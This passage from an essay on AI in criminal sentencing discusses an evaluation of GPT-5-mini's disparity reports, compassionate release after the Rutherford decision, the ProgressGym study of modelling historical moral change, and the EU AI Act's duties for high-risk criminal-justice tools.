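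Komarla tested 30 of the model's reports. Human evaluators scored them 0.76 out of 1 on average, and GPT-5-mini scored its own work 0.71. None of the reports attributed a disparity to the supposed criminality of a racial group. They were weakest at explaining what small samples mean, where the human scores were only about 0.6. A lawyer who missed that weakness could take to court a claim based on a handful of cases.

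The test measured the quality of the reports, not whether they helped anyone get a shorter sentence. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three statistical claims that trial courts had decided after a full hearing, and the courts rejected two. The records also leave out people who avoided prison, so they cannot show whether judges were more likely to give white defendants probation. A search for racial disparities will not find a sentence that is equally excessive for everyone.

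Finding an unjust sentence achieves little if no court may change it. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that federal judges granted 481 of just over 2,500 requests for compassionate release in fiscal year 2024. They cited an unusually long sentence and a change in the law in about a fifth of the cases they granted. *Rutherford* will probably prevent many such releases. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Supreme Court Majority Rules that Judges Cannot Consider Changing Views of Crime* criticizes the decision, but its title overstates the ruling, which is about changes that Congress chose not to apply to existing sentences. Judges can still release people for reasons such as illness or old age.

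### Learning from past changes in morality

A more ambitious idea is to train models on how moral views have changed, so that they can anticipate the next change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used each century's texts to train two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of nine centuries. The researchers set three tasks for methods of aligning AI with human values: keeping up with values as they change, predicting later values from earlier ones, and influencing simulated people without holding back their moral development.

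Some of the methods Qiu and colleagues tested extend past trends. If approval of a punishment were 0.9 in one century, 0.7 in the next and 0.5 in the one after, a straight-line projection for the following century would be 0.3. In the prediction task, whether extending trends did better than adopting each century's values depended on the training technique. Qiu and colleagues call these results "merely exploratory" and acknowledge that the texts have little cultural diversity and that the models may represent people of the past poorly. The models also started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern writing.

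A deeper problem for sentencing is that the prediction task rewards a model for getting close to later values, as if later values were always better. A model that in 1970 had predicted America's later turn to longer sentences would have scored better than one that kept to the milder views of that year. The task's century-long steps are also far too long for a norm like the IPP, which Parliament introduced and abolished within a decade. Extending trends could still suggest which practices deserve a closer look, but it would give a judge no reason to shorten a sentence today.

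### What the EU AI Act requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so a risk score for a convicted person may still be lawful.

Most tools that assess the risk of reoffending count as "high-risk" under the Act, as do tools that help judges interpret the law or apply it to the facts. The rules also cover prison and probation services. Developers must check their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee and overrule it. If the system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that its biased output becomes training data. Public bodies must assess such a system's effect on fundamental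 rights before using it.

None of these duties requires anyone to ask whether the usual sentence is too long. A tool that accurately reproduced excessive sentences could meet the Act's accuracy standard, although an official could raise the problem in the assessment of fundamental rights. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for tools used in criminal justice.
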